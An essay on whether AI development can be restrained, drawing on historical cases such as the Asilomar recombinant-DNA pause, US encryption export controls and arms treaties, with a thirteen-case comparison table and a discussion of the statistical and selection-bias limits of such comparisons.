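In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory. She would put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), her instructor called Berg and urged him to stop because the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg saw no real danger at first, but dropped the experiment after consulting colleagues.

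By 1973 other researchers had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the signers, such as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance. Grace found in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that everyone complied, including those who disagreed.

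In February 1975, 155 people, including 21 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. Most wanted recombinant DNA research to resume with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed laboratories and safer strains of bacteria. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes "virtually unanimous" support for that principle. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research in the United States, issued guidelines based on the conference's advice, and scientists who ignored them could lose their grants.

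According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1979 because no recombinant experiment with *E. coli* had done any harm. Imperiale and Casadevall judge in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) that the original fears were greatly overstated. The pause may therefore have prevented no harm, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

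The biologists gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and came before anyone had a product to sell. The field was small, and future Nobel laureates led the effort. Grace noted in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, but the heads of three leading AI companies have since called for limits. Unlike them, though, Berg could drop an experiment without having to answer to shareholders.

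Money was already starting to matter in biology too. Stanford applied for a patent on the new technique in November 1974, during the pause. In early 1977, a San Francisco researcher trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory kept working with the results after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later.

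The scientists also weren't the only ones regulating their research. On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the city council could have banned the work if the board had failed to agree on rules. The rules the city adopted in February 1977 were stricter than the federal ones, yet Cambridge became a center of the biotechnology industry. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that self-policing was a small part of a much longer negotiation. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, recalled "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after the conference. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills, none of which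 passed.

Asilomar's organizers made agreement easier by leaving out the hardest subjects, which were weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, according to the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). Their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons program at the time.

Biologists did worse with CRISPR, a more precise tool for editing genes. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on making heritable changes to the genes of human embryos. Three years later a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. China sent him to prison for three years. When scientists proposed a new moratorium in 2019, however, leading colleagues opposed it. Vermeer points out that more people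 and more money were involved than in 1975, and that the dispute was about ethics as well as safety.

An earlier attempt at self-restraint had backfired. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission, and some journals began holding papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took this as confirmation that fission could produce terrible weapons, and pressed their government harder to take the subject seriously. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing might alert its rivals in the same way.

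### How encryption escaped control

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s the American government had little competition in making strong encryption. Then university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

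The NSA tried to stop federal funding for the research and warned the organizers of a scientific meeting that they might be breaking arms-export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, it began talking openly with universities in 1979. The two sides agreed on a limited security review of new research, and Vermeer credits that agreement with the early success of the controls.

For the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies generally couldn't export the strongest ones unless officials could obtain a spare key. These restrictions mattered little while few businesses needed encryption, but by the 1990s banks, hospitals and online shops depended on it. American software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals. Civil-liberties groups didn't want the government to hold keys to private messages. Users copied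 free programs such as PGP across borders.

In 1996 the US National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Legislation and free-speech court cases weakened the export controls further, and the government dropped most of them by about 2000. The controls had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. Although the controls were meant to protect Americans, they also left Americans easier to hack, because they led engineers to build deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into common standards. Researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2023.

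Self-interest and public pressure both worked against controls on encryption. Encryption is harder to control than frontier AI training, because one programmer can write an encryption program on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model takes a large data center. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them as easily as people copied the encryption program PGP. Vermeer therefore warns against relying on controls over software or weights. He also advises governments to avoid policies that set national security against economic strength. That may be impossible for AI, because any serious delay will cost someone money.

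### Thirteen cases side by side

In the table, "gain forgone" means what the parties gave up, or would have given up, by holding back.

| Case | Gain forgone | Substitute | Agreement on harm | Main actors | Checking | Route that did most | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Large | None | Partial | Two states | Hard | None succeeded | Never began |
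| US drug law, 1962 | Small | Tested drugs | High | Many companies | Easy | Institutional design | 64 years so far |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Small | Underground tests | High | Three states | Easy | Self-interest | 63 years so far |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Medium | Allies' protection | High | Many states | Moderate | Institutional design | 56 years so far, with breaches |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Small | Nuclear weapons | High | Many states | Hard | Self-interest | Soviet Union broke it for about 20 years |
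| Asilomar, 1974–75 | Small | Safer experiments | Partial | A small field of scientists | Moderate | Persuasion among peers | Seven-month pause, then rules that loosened |
| US encryption controls, 1970s | Small, then large | Weaker encryption | Low | Many companies and users | Hard | Institutional design | About 20 years |
| CFC treaty, 1987 | Small | New chemicals | High | Few companies | Easy | Self-interest | 37 years so far |
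| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium | Other nuclear weapons | Partial | Two states | Moderate | Self-interest | About 31 years |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Small | Other weapons | High | Many states | Moderate | Institutional design | 29 years so far, with breaches |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Large | Few | Partial | Many states | Moderate | None succeeded | Never bound the US |
| GM crops in Europe, 1999 | Small | Ordinary crops | Low | Few companies | Easy | Public pressure | 27 years so far, with some approvals |
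| Cage-free eggs, 2015 | Small | Cage-free eggs | Partial | Many companies | Moderate | Public pressure | 11 years so far, with lapses |

Most of these entries are judgements, and only the dates in the last column are close to a matter of record. Historians still argue about what produced the INF Treaty. DuPont turned against CFCs partly because it expected strict rules, so someone else might credit the Montreal Protocol to institutional design. Scientists who think Europe gave up better harvests would call the gain from GM crops medium or large. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, and may unconsciously rate a gain as small because people gave it up. Two people rating the cases separately, from descriptions that left out the endings, would produce a more trustworthy table.

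### Patterns, and how easily they break

Restraint seems to last longer when actors give up little by it. Of the eight cases where they always gave up little, only the biological weapons ban failed badly. The two cases where they would have given up a lot throughout, the Baruch Plan and Kyoto, never restrained the countries that mattered most. Encryption is better evidence than either of these, because the same country kept similar controls while few businesses wanted encryption and abandoned them once many did. But the internet also made programs easier to copy, which may partly explain the change.

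Agreement that something is harmful seems to matter less than one might expect. Europeans kept GM crops out of their fields although many scientists thought them safe, while the Soviet Union built biological weapons although almost every government condemned them. We also can't infer much from the number of actors, since the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on nuclear weapons in 1946 but succeeded in 1987. Public pressure had the most effect where companies sold to ordinary shoppers and could switch cheaply to an alternative.

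The most striking pattern is that all three cases in which cheating was hard to detect failed badly. Four of the thirteen cases failed badly overall: the Baruch Plan, Kyoto, the biological weapons ban and encryption. If those four failures had fallen at random, the chance that they would include all three hard-to-check cases would be only 1.4%. But the United States kept its side of the biological weapons ban, so someone could reasonably count the ban as a partial success. Only two of the three hard-to-check cases would then have failed, and luck would produce at least two failures among those three 11% of the time.

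Changing one entry therefore turns a strong result into a weak one. The cases also aren't independent, because six concern weapons of mass destruction and mostly involve the same superpowers. Searching five columns also gives five chances to find a pattern by luck. The link between checking and success is believable more because the individual histories explain it than because of the count.

### Famous cases mislead

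Suppose campaigners opposed 100 technologies and governments restricted ten of them. Someone who studied only those ten would find protest in every case and might conclude that it works, although it failed to stop the other 90. If governments also restricted a tenth of the technologies that nobody protested against, protest may have made no difference.

Charlie Harrison's Effective Altruism Forum study, which estimated how much protest contributed to the CFC bans, runs this risk because it looks mainly at cases where governments or companies held back. Arguments that restraint is hopeless also rely on selected cases. In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues that powerful technologies nearly always spread, and he cites inventions that did, such as the printing press. Harrison answers that the printing press and electricity began with individual inventors, so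 they are poor guides to a technology controlled by a few rich companies and rival states. Vermeer chose his four cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI.

The table has the same weakness. The failures it includes are famous ones, and historians rarely write about petitions that ministers ignored or treaties that diplomats never drafted.

### Technologies that nobody built

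Famous cases can also make restraint look rarer than it is, because people remember the weapons that armies used and forget those that were never built. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects examples of restraint. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

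Later observers often assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas thinks this leads us to underestimate how often states have held back, and that they have done so more often than their interests alone would predict. His list of cases is probably incomplete, since governments keep some abandoned projects secret.

But many of his examples have little to do with danger. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were risky, but they were also expensive. By Maas's own account, concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion drove the decision in only a few cases. Those cases are the most relevant to AI, because its developers already know it works and makes money.

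Two of his examples come from AI itself. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency, DARPA, canceled a ten-year program to build "machines that think". Neural networks, the approach behind today's leading models, may also have been delayed for decades because early funding and hardware favored a different approach. Neither setback was permanent or a response to danger. They suggest that a shortage of money or suitable computers can delay AI for years, but others may return to the idea once conditions improve.

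Maas doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy. States found it easier to abandon technologies that took years to produce anything useful, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. AI earns money at every stage and belongs to several competing companies. The public has grown more hostile to AI since he wrote, as the votes against data centers suggest, so a lack of public opposition may now be less of an obstacle.

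### Would it have happened anyway?

Harrison originally measured a protest's influence as 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without it. A commenter pointed out that this wrongly assumes the protest made the restraint certain. An event can happen without having been certain, as when a coin lands heads.

Suppose a ban had a 20% chance of passing without protests and a 30% chance with them. If protests took place and the ban passed, the original method would credit the protesters with 80 percentage points, when they added only ten. Given that the ban passed, there would be a two-in-three chance that it would have passed without them (assuming that the protests never put anyone off).

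Harrison accepted the criticism and redefined his measure as the difference between the two probabilities. His lowest estimate is 1 to 10 percentage points, for the stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990, and his highest is 40 to 70, for Britain's tougher climate targets of 2019. He put Europe's moratorium on GM crops at 30 to 50. The correction fixed the arithmetic, but the estimates are still rough guesses because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. Harrison also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. The rainfall studies of the Tea Party and the 1968 riots are more trustworthy because their comparisons depend on the weather rather than on the researcher's judgment.

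The same doubt applies to private advisers and treaties. Many countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty would never have built a bomb, so counting all of them as successes would overstate the treaty's effect, much as Harrison's first measure overstated the protesters' effect.

### Railways, refrigerants or bombs?

Another commenter told Harrison that AI is more like the railways than like CFCs. He argued that companies would spend tens of billions of dollars lobbying to protect their profits, and that governments would see AI as vital to competing with other countries. Harrison replied that campaigners had beaten rich industries before. A 2010 German law that let nuclear power stations run longer would have earned energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. The government reversed course after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

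Germany is an exception to the pattern that restraint lasts only when it requires little sacrifice, though it could get electricity from other sources. But the railway comparison has become stronger since that exchange. Harrison was reassured that the AI companies were small, and put Anthropic's value at about $5 billion. When the company went public in November 2026, it was worth about 400 times as much.

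If AI is like the railways, campaigners probably can't stop it, but governments may still make it safer. In June 1889 a runaway train killed about 80 people near Armagh in Ireland, and within three months Parliament passed a law under which railways had to fit automatic brakes to passenger trains. The comparison fails for the worst AI risks, because too few people might survive such a disaster to make AI safer afterwards.

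Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that it resembles all of them and none. The right model, he argues, depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, governments could borrow from nuclear controls, perhaps including an international agency.
- If it poses little danger, they could leave most decisions to private bodies, as the United States did with the internet.
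- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, strict controls could fail as they did for encryption. Governments would do better to build agreement among researchers and companies, as biologists did at Asilomar.

He also doubts that a moratorium can work without agreement about the risks, and cites the failure of the 2023 pause letter. When he wrote, descriptions of an AI catastrophe were much less detailed than those of nuclear war. The attack on Hugging Face has since made one part of the danger more concrete but did not produce the kind of agreement he had in mind.

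Nuclear technology is now the closest comparison for frontier AI, because training takes so many chips. If training becomes much cheaper, AI will move towards the last of Vermeer's possibilities, for which he offers the least guidance. Asilomar depended on a small profession whose members mostly wanted the same thing, and a single scientist broke the later consensus against creating gene-edited babies.

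Waiting to see which comparison fits is also risky. The technology scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but by the time people can see what harm it does, changing it has become expensive. For example, governments could have redesigned the early internet fairly cheaply, but few people then foresaw attacks on hospitals or power grids.

How well the past applies also depends on what campaigners ask for. A rule that made developers admit inspectors and wait two months between models would hold them back far less than a halt, and inspectors could check compliance fairly well. Such a rule resembles the cases in which restraint lasted, though a two-month wait matters more in a close race than in a university laboratory. Of the thirteen cases, a long halt most resembles the Baruch Plan. It would require companies and governments to give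 up an enormous gain that has no close substitute, and there is no reliable way yet to check what rivals are doing with their chips.
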